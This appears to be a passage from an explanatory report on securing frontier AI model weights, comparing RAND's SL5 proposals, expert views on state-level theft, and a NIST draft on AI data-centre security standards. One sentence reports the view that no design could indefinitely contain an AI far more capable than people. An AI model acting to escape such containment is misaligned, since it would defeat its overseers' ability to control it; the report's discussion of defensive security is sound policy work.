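RAND (2024) said when announcing its original study that some measures against the most capable states "aren't yet feasible". In August 2026, RAND said that secure inference data centres, which it classes as SL5, could be built with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns a much narrower system. A data centre that runs one finished model with fixed software avoids most of the difficulties of securing a laboratory where hundreds of people write new code and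 train new models every day.

RAND's newer claim is still only about a design, and RAND recommends that governments and companies start on detailed plans and prototypes. Even if diodes, shielding and verified gateways each work well alone, a complete data centre could have weaknesses in how they fit together.

Thiergart argues most clearly for trying to protect systems in daily use. She called SL5 "really, really hard" and said the work had started about three years late, but believed that laboratories could still succeed and could at least make attacks much more expensive. She mainly argues that complexity gives attackers more to exploit, so designers should radically simplify AI systems. But she did not know whether a laboratory could keep running models for users at SL5 or would have to close them off completely. She also said that no design could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable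 than people, though a good one could contain it for a while.

By contrast, some unnamed experts in RAND's 2024 study thought no system could seriously hinder such a state's top-priority operations. Their pessimism has a clear basis, because a model in use has to be unencrypted somewhere, receive requests and produce answers, and people have to maintain the machines. An attacker with $1 billion and several years can work on all of these at once and needs only one attempt to succeed.

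The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, which is a modest standard. A defence that delayed a theft by two years could be worth its cost if the model was obsolete by then, but a pessimist could fairly call it a failure. Evidence is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because a state that steals weights has good reason to hide it. An SL5 data centre with no known thefts might be secure, or its weights might have been stolen without anyone noticing.

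The case for protecting narrow systems is much stronger than for protecting a whole laboratory. A small number of sites with simple software, few staff and slow outgoing links would remove many of the routes states now have for stealing model weights. For a general research laboratory, the SL5 draft depends on staff checks, data screening and chips that it says may not be good enough. It is also uncertain whether a company would accept the restrictions, particularly if its competitors do not.

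### Official standards and legal duties

RAND's security levels are benchmarks, not legal requirements. The SL5 draft is also voluntary, and a company's own security chief would certify that its buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives as much assurance as government certification.

The US government has begun to write its own standards. Its AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the standards agency NIST, is a step towards them. It was open for public comment from 27 July to 25 September. The draft builds on SP 800-234, NIST's earlier security controls for the high-performance computers that scientists use, and examines how AI data centres differ.

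Their draft sets no SL3 or SL5 requirement and is voluntary for private organisations. It covers the computing environment, including storage, accelerators and management controllers, but leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to separate work. It therefore omits much of what distinguishes the SL5 draft from ordinary computer security. Guo and Tomlinson say that work on a security framework for the entire data centre is ongoing.

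The people writing these documents are in contact with each other. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed Thiergart on SL5, Jair Aguirre of RAND on SL3, and Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data-centre security standard. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft both adapt NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, which would make it easier to include parts of both in an official standard.

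A voluntary standard can become binding through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53 and that the finished data-centre guidance may also appear in procurement rules. A laboratory that sells to the government could then have to follow the guidance even if no law applied to the whole industry. According to Mondaq, US agencies are already banning certain foreign-made data-centre equipment, but these bans limit what an operator may buy without setting an overall level of security.

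Operators can start securing their data centres before a standard is finished. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that they start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where accelerator networks need something different. It also recommends isolating the management network, treating it as one of their most sensitive systems, and protecting checkpoint storage just as strictly. These steps do not require a shielded building, and they address two of the easier ways to bypass a DPU.
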